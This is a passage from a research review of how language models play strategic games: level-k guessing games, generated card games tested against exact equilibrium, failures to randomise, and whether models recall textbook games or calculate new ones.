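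In their main new game, five players sit in a ring. Each picks a number from 1 to 20 and earns that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number and 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-0 player picks 20. The successive best responses are then 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, and back to 20. The best response to 11 is 18 because it earns 18 + 3 = 21, while 8 would earn 8 + 10 = 18 and 20 would earn 20. A model that only subtracts 3 each time would pick 8, showing that it was not computing best responses.

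Zhang and Sarkar added altered versions of three known games: the money request game, an auction in which both bidders pay their bids, and a game in which two players demand shares of a prize. In these games the best response changes by the same amount at almost every level, so a model can extrapolate without working through each step. The ring game is therefore their best evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

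Zhang and Sarkar tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9, which requires reasoning at depths 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the rest. The table shows the lowest and highest rates at which the four models chose the action the researchers counted as correct. For the condition with past moves, it uses results from the lowest of three noise settings.

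| Game | Opponent's level described | Level inferred from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Money request (altered) | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 1–3% |

When the prompt described the opponent's level, Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy in every game. The other three models were right 71 to 93% of the time, and Sonnet was within one level at least 91% of the time. The ring results stop at depth 9 because the correct action at depth 10 is 20 again. When Sonnet wrote out its chain of best responses, the individual steps were right but the chain was too short. It began to fall one level short at about the point where the prompt switched from describing the opponent in words to stating a level number, so the wording may be partly responsible. Zhang and Sarkar also explicitly requested reasoning for Gemma and Qwen but left Sonnet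 and DeepSeek on their default settings.

These results agree with those from Shadarevian and colleagues' card games, in which models replied almost perfectly to disclosed opponents. They are much better than those of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash in Kader and Lee's test, where neither model could find the best reply to a single stated guess.

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply, by amounts that differ between games, when models must infer the opponent's level from past play. This result is harder to interpret, because the past moves were noisy but Zhang and Sarkar scored each answer against the opponent's intended move. If the opponent's next move is as noisy as its past ones, the action they count as correct is often not the best response.

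In the demand game, two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If their demands are compatible, both get what they demanded. If not, a player who demanded less than the other gets 80% of their demand, and anyone else gets nothing. A level-1 opponent intends to demand 19, so the scoring expects a reply of 18. But under Zhang and Sarkar's noise formula, this opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time and usually demands less. Demanding 18 therefore earns 5.9 on average, and demanding 15 earns 10.5. In the auction, the same calculation gives a best bid of 3 against a level-1 opponent, while the scoring expects 2. This may be why the models' bids were within one level of the expected answer 78 to 90% of the time but seldom matched it.

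One of the errors the paper describes in detail was the better choice. Against a level-9 opponent in the altered money request game, the expected answer was 50, but in 64 of 80 trials the models asked for 70. Asking for 70 guarantees 70, while asking for 50 averages only 68.3, because it earns a bonus of 24 only if the opponent asks for exactly 52, which happens about 76% of the time. Models may still be worse at inferring an opponent's strategy than at using a description of it, but we can't tell by how much from these accuracy figures. A fairer score would compare each answer's expected payoff with the best available against the noisy opponent.

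Models were also more often right when they wrote that the opponent was reasoning about them. Across all three noise levels, DeepSeek was right in 21% of those trials and 10% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the same scoring problem affects it.

### One model family, and play over several rounds

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* provides a cleaner test of scale because it compares six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. None of these models has reasoning training. At moderate randomness settings, guesses in the two-thirds game fell as size increased, except at 3 and 32 billion parameters. The 3-billion model guessed about 0.9, close to equilibrium, but only when its parameters were compressed to 4 bits each. It guessed 44.5 at 8 bits and 39.2 at 16 bits. The 32-billion model guessed 44.44 at every setting. On the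 level-k scale, that is less than one step of reasoning from the midpoint of 50. But 44.44 also equals 100 × (2/3)², so the model may have taken two steps from the top of the range instead.

The study finds a more regular effect of size in a public goods game, where it told models what the others would contribute. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 more, the 7-billion model 0.25 to 0.34 and the 32-billion model 0.47 to 0.70. The study treats this slope as comparable to reasoning depth, which is doubtful because each token in the pot returned only 0.4 to the giver. Giving nothing is therefore the dominant strategy in a single round, and the slope should be zero. The larger models' slopes were instead closer to those of people, which are typically 0.5 to 0.7. That leaves the guessing game as the main evidence that scale increases depth, and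 the largest model is an exception there.

Over ten rounds of the public goods game, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, out of 20, while the Qwen 2.5 models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the type of game. But when the prompt announced the final round, it kept contributing at all but one of the randomness settings, even though cooperating could no longer earn a later reward. In the study's interpretation, the models retrieve a level of play that suits the kind of game and stay there, without updating their beliefs or reasoning back from the end. The frontier models that Affonso tested did defect in the last round. They differ from Qwen 2.5 in size, generation and, in some cases, reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't show which of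 these caused the difference in play.

Kader and Lee did find that models adjust their guesses over repeated rounds. They had groups of 11 copies of a model play the guessing game ten times, and told each copy the average and the target after every round. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Flash ended close to 0, and the reasoning models got there faster. This is evidence of learning, but the models may not have been reasoning more deeply about others. If every player starts at 50 and then guesses two thirds of the last average, the guesses fall to 1.3 by round ten without anyone thinking more than one step ahead.

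## Frontier models against exact equilibrium in card games

In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that earns few points may have reasoned badly or may have chosen to help its partner. Two-player zero-sum games remove that ambiguity because one player's gain is the other's loss, so cooperation cannot benefit both. If a model is told to win chips and keeps choosing moves that lose them, it is playing poorly. These games also provide a fixed standard, because an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent.

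The largest test of this kind is GENSTRAT, Shadarevian and colleagues' system for generating new card games. In the games small enough to solve, frontier models (the most capable of 2026) broke even against exact equilibrium play. They did not randomise as the equilibrium requires, which does not hurt their results against that opponent but could against one who knew their habits.

### New games from a generator

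Shadarevian and colleagues wanted games that no model could have memorised, so they used a program to generate new ones. It starts from simple poker, in which two players put chips into a pot, receive private cards, bet, and compare hands. It draws the other rules at random, including the deck, the order of betting, auctions, rounds in which both players move at once, and conditions that decide whether a phase happens. The program rejects a game if, for example, random play takes more than ten moves per player, or one seat wins more than 65% of decided deals. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and the researchers picked 50 that differed from each other as much as possible.

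One of the 50 games uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and of hearts. Each player starts with ten chips, puts three in the pot and gets three cards. Certain hands let a player look at one of the opponent's cards. In the first betting round, players can bet as much as they have left. Before the second round, each may look at another of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of paying a chip for it, and then both draw a card. More moves can follow, such as a round in which both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff. The higher total wins, with 3 extra points for a pair of jacks and 3 fewer for each king, so a king (13) is worth the same as a ten.

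Planning helps in this game. Only two cards remain after the deal, so once both players have drawn, each can work out the opponent's whole hand from their own. The look, which may cost a chip, therefore reveals only what the player will know a moment later anyway, though this isn't in the rulebook.

The researchers also scored every game on five scales by simulating simple strategies, without using any language model's results. *State space* counts the situations a player can face. *Temporal contingency* measures how much the comparison between actions depends on unseen cards and later play, and *opponent dependence* measures how much it depends on who the opponent is. The other two measure how much a player gains from using their own cards and how much they lose by narrowly missing the best action.

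### Fifty games, twelve models

Nine models played in April and May 2026 and three more in September, for a total of 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, and each pair of models played each deal twice with the seats swapped. The models had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know which model they faced.

To rank the models, Shadarevian and colleagues fitted

y = αᵢ − αⱼ + ε

where y is the chips that model i gained in a match minus the chips that model j gained, each α is a model's strength, and ε is everything else, mostly luck. The strengths sum to zero, so a positive number means better than the average of the twelve. The formula predicts a margin of 3.01 chips between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, and when the two met, the average margin was 3.26. (A margin of 3 means that 1.5 chips changed hands, because it counts one player's gain and the other's loss.)

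| Model | Strength (chips per game) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
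| DeepSeek v3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The order of the top four models is uncertain, partly because the September models each played only three to five opponents. The broad tiers are much more certain, and the gaps between them widen as the games get harder. On the eight most complex games, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.6 chips instead of 3.3. Some of that increase comes from higher stakes, but on a common payoff scale the gap on the hard games was still 1.35 times as large.

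The ranking also carried over to other games. On ten newly generated games, the models' order closely matched the researchers' predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.83 on ten card games without betting and 0.95 on a pooled set of six games that included a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. General capability explains only part of this. When Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers, the correlation with the six-game set was still 0.90. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest LMArena score of the models they compared but tied for fifth at cards.

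These results are hard to reconcile with the narrow-skill view, at least for the best models of 2026. They also support one half of the developer view. Given identical prompts, pairs of models with similar strength chose the same move more often than other pairs did, but pairs from the same company did not. This suggests that strategic skill converges across companies.

### Ninety-nine per cent of moves without regret

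Shadarevian and colleagues computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games. Ten models then played a total of 1,080 matches against these strategies, playing each deal from both seats. This cancels any seat advantage, so a perfect player would average zero. The five frontier models averaged −0.004 chips per deal, and the three weakest models averaged −0.88.

The interval around the frontier result runs from −0.24 to +0.28 chips per deal, so the matches alone can't rule out a loss of a fifth of a chip per deal. The researchers therefore also calculated the regret of 66,306 individual decisions from the tournament, in 24 of the solved games, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. As the games got harder, the share of zero-regret decisions fell from 98% to 93% for frontier models as a group and from 89% to 69% for the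 weakest models.

Even weak models chose correctly 89% of the time in the easiest games, so many of these decisions were evidently easy. The results for the hardest third cover only two of its 16 games, because the researchers could not score the rest. GPT-6 Astra stayed at or above 98.6% at every level of difficulty, while most other frontier models fell to between 87% and 95% on the hardest games.

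### Breaking even without randomising

At some points in these games, every optimal strategy is mixed. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times at each of these points. The strongest models nearly always chose the action that the equilibrium uses more often, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of the points. The researchers conclude that no model mixes as the equilibrium does, although GPT-5.4 came close enough that the difference could be chance.

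One of the simpler games shows why this didn't hurt them. It has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the rules publicly reveal who holds the queen, so a bet against the queen must come from the jack or the king. In equilibrium, a player always bets the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13, so 9 of every 22 bets are bluffs. At that rate, the holder of the queen earns the same by calling as by folding, so a model can always fold the queen or always call against this opponent without earning less.

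*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) names two kinds of error. An *expected value mistake* is taking an action that the equilibrium never uses and that loses chips against it. A *frequency mistake* is taking an action from the equilibrium mixture too often or too rarely, which does not lower the player's expected winnings against a fixed equilibrium opponent.

In the three-card game, too, equilibrium play fell short of a best response. GPT-6 Astra's strength was −0.95, although that figure may be unreliable because there were so few matches. It lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama 3.3, which always called with the queen. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which was right because the other models almost never bluffed. Both had worked out the equilibrium in their reasoning, but they made different assumptions about the opponent and had little chance to check them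 in a single deal.

### What an informed opponent could gain

In the solved card games, an opponent can gain little from a model's failure to mix. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated this gain assuming that all the model's other moves followed the equilibrium. It was 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 on average against the top tier and 0.13 against the weakest. One likely reason the gains are small is that private cards already make a player's actions hard to predict. Even if a player always bets a king and always checks a ten, the opponent can't see which card the player holds. These figures leave out whatever an opponent could gain from the model's other errors, so they don't measure the full exploitability of its play.

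The cost is much higher in games without private cards. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a version of matching pennies, in which the row player wants to match and the column player wants to mismatch. With one set of prizes, in dollars, the game was:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 800, 100 | 100, 200 |
| **Bottom** | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

The prize of 800 doesn't affect how often the row player should choose Top. The row player has to keep the column player indifferent, which, given the column player's prizes, means choosing Top and Bottom equally often. The column player then earns 150 from either choice. The prize of 800 instead affects the column player, who must choose Left only one time in eight so that Top and Bottom both earn the row player 187.50.

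With prizes in these proportions, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies when they reasoned before answering. A column player who knew this could choose Right every time and earn close to 200 instead of 150, which would leave the row player with little more than 100. In the original human experiment, 96% of subjects made the same error by choosing Top.

Foster read a sample of the reasoning and found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8 always computed the right mixture and then argued for a single action, so ignorance of the equilibrium doesn't explain the result. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that the equilibrium amounts to flipping a coin and continued, "But since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (2025) had already described models that work out the right strategy in such a game and then fail to carry it out.

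Foster also gave the models a tool that returns a random number and calculated how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn by learning each model's habits.

| Model | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | −2% |
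| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56% | 14% |

With the random-number tool, the gains against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other models remained predictable, in some cases because they didn't use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of its decisions when the row player's top prize was raised, but used it without trouble when Foster removed the game and told it to choose an option with a given probability. Without the tool, every model failed to follow that instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the likelier option, even when told to choose it two thirds of the time.

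Foster's percentages assume an opponent who has seen how the model answers that exact prompt, with the options in the same order. The prompt also did not tell the model to maximise earnings, and with the larger prize the game is no longer zero-sum. In half of the replies Foster read from Claude Haiku 5.5 as column player, the model chose Left because it could raise the two players' joint earnings. This departs from equilibrium, but it may reflect the model's priorities more than its skill.

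Models may fail partly because they don't see why randomising matters. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), stronger models randomised more when told that random play was the equilibrium, while weaker models played predictably under every prompt. The stronger models also stopped randomising against weaker opponents and exploited their patterns, as a best response requires.

Choosing good moves is a different skill from writing down the equilibrium, and small models can be very poor at writing it down. The small model that Nie and colleagues tested correctly wrote down the equilibrium for only 2% of unnamed five-by-five payoff tables.

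### Opponents whose strategy is known or hidden

The clearest evidence on best response comes from GENSTRAT, where models played against programmed opponents, either with the opponent's program in the prompt or with no information about it. The table gives scores for the five games whose best response can be computed, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best.

| Model | Program disclosed | Program hidden |
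|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

(Scores above 1 come from sampling error.) The hidden scores don't mean that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned badly, because nobody can fully exploit a strategy they haven't seen, and one deal reveals little of it. Across all 20 games with programs, the three models that played with and without disclosure gained an average of 0.72 chips per game from it.

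Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, ranked only eighth in the tournament but responded to a disclosed strategy about as well as the frontier models did. Finding the best reply to a known opponent no longer separates the leading models from decent smaller ones. Llama 3.3, with more than twice as many parameters, scored the same whether or not it was given the strategy. Its scores are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, but any benefit was clearly far smaller than Gemma 4's.

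### More thinking

When Shadarevian and colleagues compared low-effort and high-effort versions of four models, all four won more chips with more thinking.

| Model | Gain from high effort (chips per game) | 95% interval | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to 1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to 2.00 | 32 |

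Only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro is significant, and it comes from three games. If thinking made no difference, all four results would still be positive one time in 16. More thinking probably helps, but this experiment is too small to show by how much. Provost and colleagues' poker results are also inconclusive. GPT-5.3 lost slightly less at its highest reasoning setting than at the one below, but the difference was well within the margin of error and the run cost more than three times as much.

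Reasoning can make play worse when the equilibrium requires mixing. Foster ran Qwen 3.8 with reasoning on and off in matching pennies games at three scales, all with prizes in the same proportions as in the table above. As the row player, the model chose Top 65% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it, while the equilibrium rate was 50%. As the column player, it chose Left 52% of the time without reasoning and 2% with it, which is closer to the equilibrium rate of 12.5% but overshoots it. In both roles, reasoning made the model favour one action more strongly, as the optimiser view predicts, but did not produce equilibrium play.

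Shadarevian and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grade the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves. It scored each from 0 to 3 on reasoning about the player's own private cards, future turns, and the opponent. An extra point for reasoning about private cards was associated with 1.15 more chips per game in games where private information mattered most than in other games. For reasoning about future turns, the corresponding difference was 0.93 chips in games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent had no such association, even in games with high opponent dependence.

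Four graders produced the same pattern on a smaller sample, but the pattern is only a correlation. A model may write more about its hand on the moves where the hand decides the result. The first two associations also weren't significant with an earlier set of complexity scales.

However, the tournament results point the same way. The top six models' lead over the bottom three was 1.89 chips larger in the games with the highest temporal contingency than in those with the lowest, and it shrank as opponent dependence rose. In these games, the leading models' advantage seems to come more from planning through a complicated deal than from predicting other players, the benefit attributed to reasoning training in the previous sections. The format may explain this, since a model that plays one deal against a stranger and then forgets it has hardly any opportunity to study its opponent.

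### Beyond the solved games

The other 23 GENSTRAT games, most of them too large to solve, include most of the games on which the models differed most. Full-size poker gives some idea of what may happen in these games. Provost and colleagues had models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program that closely approximates equilibrium. Every model lost. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). GPT-4 lost 136, more than the 65 a player would lose by folding every hand.

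Because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, the models' failure to mix their actions can't explain these losses. They must have chosen actions with lower expected value than the alternatives, which frontier models rarely did in the solved GENSTRAT games. Some mistakes were elementary. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits.

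*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) later tested GPT-5.5 against the same program. The model lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands with an ordinary prompt and 5.7 when the prompt included expert players' advice for the current situation. Both poker studies predate GPT-6 Astra. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, also did worse than a specialist. An agent trained for Liar's Poker, a game of bidding and bluffing, won 55% of 1,000 hands.

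The GENSTRAT tournament also can't show whether size or training produced the leading models' skill, because its twelve models differ in both, as well as in generation and developer. Llama 3.3 finished far below the much smaller Gemma 4, so parameter count alone doesn't determine the order, but Gemma 4 is also newer. The thinking-budget test avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself, but it measures only the effect of more thinking. Its largest gain was 0.53 chips per game, compared with a gap of 3.3 chips between the strongest and weakest models in the tournament.

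## Recognising famous games versus calculating new ones

Frontier models play well in card games that a program generated for the test, so memory of published solutions can't explain those results. But most game-theory experiments on language models use the prisoner's dilemma, rock-paper-scissors and a few other games whose solutions appear in textbooks. To separate recall from calculation, researchers have removed the games' names, changed their payoffs and generated new games, mostly in tests of models far smaller than those at the top of the card-game ranking.

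### From named games to anonymous tables

Nie and colleagues report the sharpest drop in performance from textbook games to new ones. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and report that it solved textbook games perfectly, though they describe that test only briefly. They then gave it unnamed zero-sum games with random whole-number payoffs from −9 to 9 and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. It succeeded on 34% of two-by-two games, 18% of three-by-three games and 2% of five-by-five games.

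Even these figures depend on lenient scoring. An answer met the 0.10 cut-off if the two players together could gain less than a fifth of the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs by switching to best responses. In a table that runs from −9 to 9, they could gain almost 3.6 points in total and the answer would still pass. The model also answered each table four times, and a program kept the answer with the lowest exploitability. When only first answers were counted, the model solved none of the five-by-five tables.

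A crude rule, in which each player always picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, does much better than the untrained model. It passes on 72% of the two-by-two tables and 28% of the five-by-five ones, even though it never randomises between actions. The untrained model was evidently not applying even this rule. However, the prompt allowed only a list of probabilities in JSON, so the test may understate what the same model could do if allowed to write out its working.

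### Training a small model to calculate

Nie and colleagues then trained the model on two-by-two and three-by-three tables only, in two different ways, and tested it on larger ones.

In the first method, imitation, a solver computes the equilibrium of each new payoff table, and training makes the model more likely to write that exact answer. For the zero-sum example at the start of this report, where Top yields 3 or 0 and Bottom yields 1 or 2, the target answer is Top with probability 0.25 and Left with probability 0.5.

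In the other method, the model writes eight answers to each table, and a program calculates the exploitability of each and gives it a reward of 1 minus that number. The model never sees a correct answer. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. In the same example, playing Top with probability 0.3 instead of 0.25 leaves a total gain of 0.1 from switching, or 0.017 after scaling. That answer would count as wrong under imitation, but here it earns a nearly perfect reward of 0.983.

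The table shows each method's average success rate over three training runs. The figures for the untrained model and those in the "best" columns count the best of four answers.

| Table size | Untrained | Least-bad rule | Imitation, best | Imitation, first answer | Reward, best | Reward, first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 34% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 77% |
| 3 × 3 | 18% | 74% | 97% | 84% | 66% | 50% |
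| 5 × 5 | 2% | 28% | 61% | 33% | 37% | 21% |
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 10% | 32% | 12% | 18% | 7% |

Both methods clearly taught the model something that carried over to larger tables. How much depends on the scoring. With the best of four answers, imitation beats the least-bad rule easily on five-by-five and seven-by-seven tables. With first answers, its lead is only five points and two points, which is within the error of a test on 50 tables, and the reward method falls behind the rule. (Picking the best of four does not require knowing the equilibrium, because a program can calculate exploitability with simple multiplication. A model that could run such a check on its own answers would get closer to the higher figures.)

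The reward method's results also varied widely between runs. Three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions reached 58%, 40% and 14% on five-by-five tables, so a researcher who trained only one model could have reported either a large success or a modest one.

Nie and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect the reward method to cope better with unfamiliar payoffs. Consider a table where Top always pays 1 and Bottom always pays 1.01. A solver's answer is to play Bottom every time. If Bottom's payoff drops to 0.99, the answer jumps to playing Top every time. A model that learns from solver answers therefore gets opposite lessons from two almost identical tables. The exploitability of always playing Bottom barely changes, from 0 to 0.01. In general, if no payoff changes by more than d, the exploitability of a fixed pair of strategies changes by at most 2d, before scaling:

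|exploitability in A − exploitability in B| ≤ 2 × max |Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ|

This follows because exploitability is the difference between two average payoffs, and changing every payoff by at most d moves each average by at most d.

The result applies to fixed strategies, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained with the reward method will do better on new payoff tables. In one test on eight-by-eight tables with payoffs drawn from a bell curve, a model trained this way succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50% for imitation. But when Nie and colleagues repeated the test with three runs and 100 tables, the reward method averaged 36% and imitation 49%.

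Tables with useless actions added give better evidence that the trained models were calculating. An action is *dominated* if another action gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. The researchers expanded a three-by-three game into a twelve-by-twelve table by adding rows worse than any in the original, and columns that were bad for the column player once those rows were removed. These additions didn't change the equilibrium. After imitation training, the model solved 95% of these tables, compared with 1% of ordinary twelve-by-twelve tables. When the added rows and columns were random instead, which changes the equilibrium, one imitation-trained model solved 6%. One reward-trained model solved 90% of the tables with dominated additions and 2% of those with random additions.

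Ignoring useless actions is a real strategic step, but the padding made these actions easy to spot because their payoffs lay outside the range of the original game. Those extreme payoffs also widened the gap that exploitability is divided by, which made the cut-off easier to meet. This can't account for the whole effect, because the untrained model still solved almost none of the padded tables. Shuffling the rows and columns, or adding the same number to every payoff, also made little difference to the trained model's reward, as expected if the model uses the numbers and not their positions.

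The model still failed on nearly all large tables without useless actions, partly because of the formatting problem described earlier. Training it to write out intermediate steps mostly fixed the formatting, with 93% of answers readable, but only 4% succeeded because the strategies themselves were poor.

### Familiar games with changed payoffs

Changing the payoffs of a famous game tests recall more directly, because the remembered answer becomes wrong. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) doubled the stakes in rock-paper-scissors when paper meets rock. In equilibrium, players then choose scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, instead of choosing each move a third of the time. The model answered much as it had in the ordinary game.

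Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tripled the same stakes and had newer models play 24 rounds. They report that many models still played each move close to a third of the time. In equilibrium, a player should now choose scissors three times in five. The player should choose rock and paper equally often the rest of the time, because scissors still loses one point to rock and wins one from paper, and the two must balance. Georgousis and colleagues instead treat a shift toward the higher-paying actions as the sign that a model has adapted, which would count the wrong change as adaptation. They also use total points as evidence, but two copies of a model that play the same mixture will average zero whether or not the mixture is correct.

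In their other test, they replaced the prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt but kept the action names "C" and "D". Mutual cooperation gives each player 6, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Defection is no longer dominant. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the expected payoff is 1 + 5q from cooperating and 2 + 2q from defecting, so cooperation is a best response whenever q is at least one third.

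In the stag hunt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned the maximum of 96 points over 16 rounds against their own copies. This is little evidence that they recalculated for the new game, because they had also cooperated in every round of the original prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1, which had mostly defected in the original, averaged about 44 points in the stag hunt. Although it was told to maximise its points, it earned only about half the maximum, not far above the 32 for constant mutual defection. R1 may have been playing the prisoner's dilemma from memory. But mutual defection is an equilibrium in the stag hunt too, so it may instead have been best-responding to a pessimistic guess about its partner.

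Georgousis and colleagues also changed only the names of the actions, and concluded that stronger models were largely unaffected. The results in the first version of their paper don't support this. In the renamed dilemma, pairs of models earned 96 points each, but 16 rounds of mutual cooperation at the stated payoffs would give 64. The figures fit the stag hunt payoffs, so the researchers may have changed the payoffs as well as the names.

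The most informative altered game is a version of the ultimatum game in Bin Tareaf (2026), *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. One player offers a share of 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, so a player who cares only about points should accept any offer. People usually reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, which earns more points than accepting any offer below 40. Twelve open models then received fixed offers from 10 to 50.

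Rejecting an offer in the new game paid 40 points, so the profitable threshold was 40. Only one model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, used that threshold. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. It was also the only model in the group with reasoning training. Qwen3-32B, which is more than four times as large, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, and in the new one it used the human threshold instead of the profitable one. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points.

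Qwen3-32B made a similar mistake in a ten-round dilemma that Bin Tareaf had altered so that cooperation was always best. It cooperated in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of last rounds. Last-round defection makes sense in the ordinary game but loses points here, so it is hard to explain except as a remembered pattern.

Size did help in one of Bin Tareaf's games, the money request game described earlier. As Qwen3's size increased from 4 to 32 billion parameters, its choices came steadily closer to the published human results. He interprets this as greater strategic depth, but better memory of the published experiment could have the same effect. He switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning, so his comparison of sizes covers only models that answer directly.

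Some effects of changing payoffs are not evidence of recall. *More at Stake* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which leaves every best response unchanged, and found that models' strategies were sensitive to the size of the stakes. If the models were recalling a strategy for a familiar game, the multiplication should have had no effect. The quantal response model predicts a change because multiplying the payoffs has the same effect as raising the precision parameter λ.

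Models also react to details with no strategic meaning. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma prompt, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models favoured whichever action was labelled A, although relabelling barely changed the beliefs indicated by their internal activity. A model that plays differently after a game is renamed or rearranged has therefore not necessarily memorised the original.

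### Errors that look like strategy

Mistakes in the test can also make models appear to follow strategies that they aren't following. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked the records of their own benchmark of 1,855 games between seven models and withdrew several of its main findings.

The most damaging error was a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Models that reason at length often reached the limit before giving a move, and the software silently filled in a fixed one. In a bluffing game, this happened in 1,274 of 1,280 entries for Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 1,101 of 1,280 for GPT-5-mini. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded empty answers as defections, and these made up 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. In an auction, the fixed move was the equilibrium bid, so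 a model that gave no answer appeared perfectly rational.

Errors of this kind mostly affect reasoning models, so they are especially misleading in comparisons with standard models. The original records would have made Kimi K2 look uncooperative. Across all models, the recorded cooperation rate in rounds nine and ten was 76%, but it rose to 89% once the invented moves were removed.

The first release had also compared the models with the wrong equilibrium. In the bluffing game, each player privately gets a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The opponent may challenge, gaining 4 points for catching a bluff and losing 2 for a false accusation. A challenger breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff, since 4 × 1/3 = 2 × 2/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun now calculate, players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and the others never do. The bluffing rate is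 therefore one third overall, but two thirds among players with a 3 or less. The first release measured bluffing in that group against a target of 0.34.

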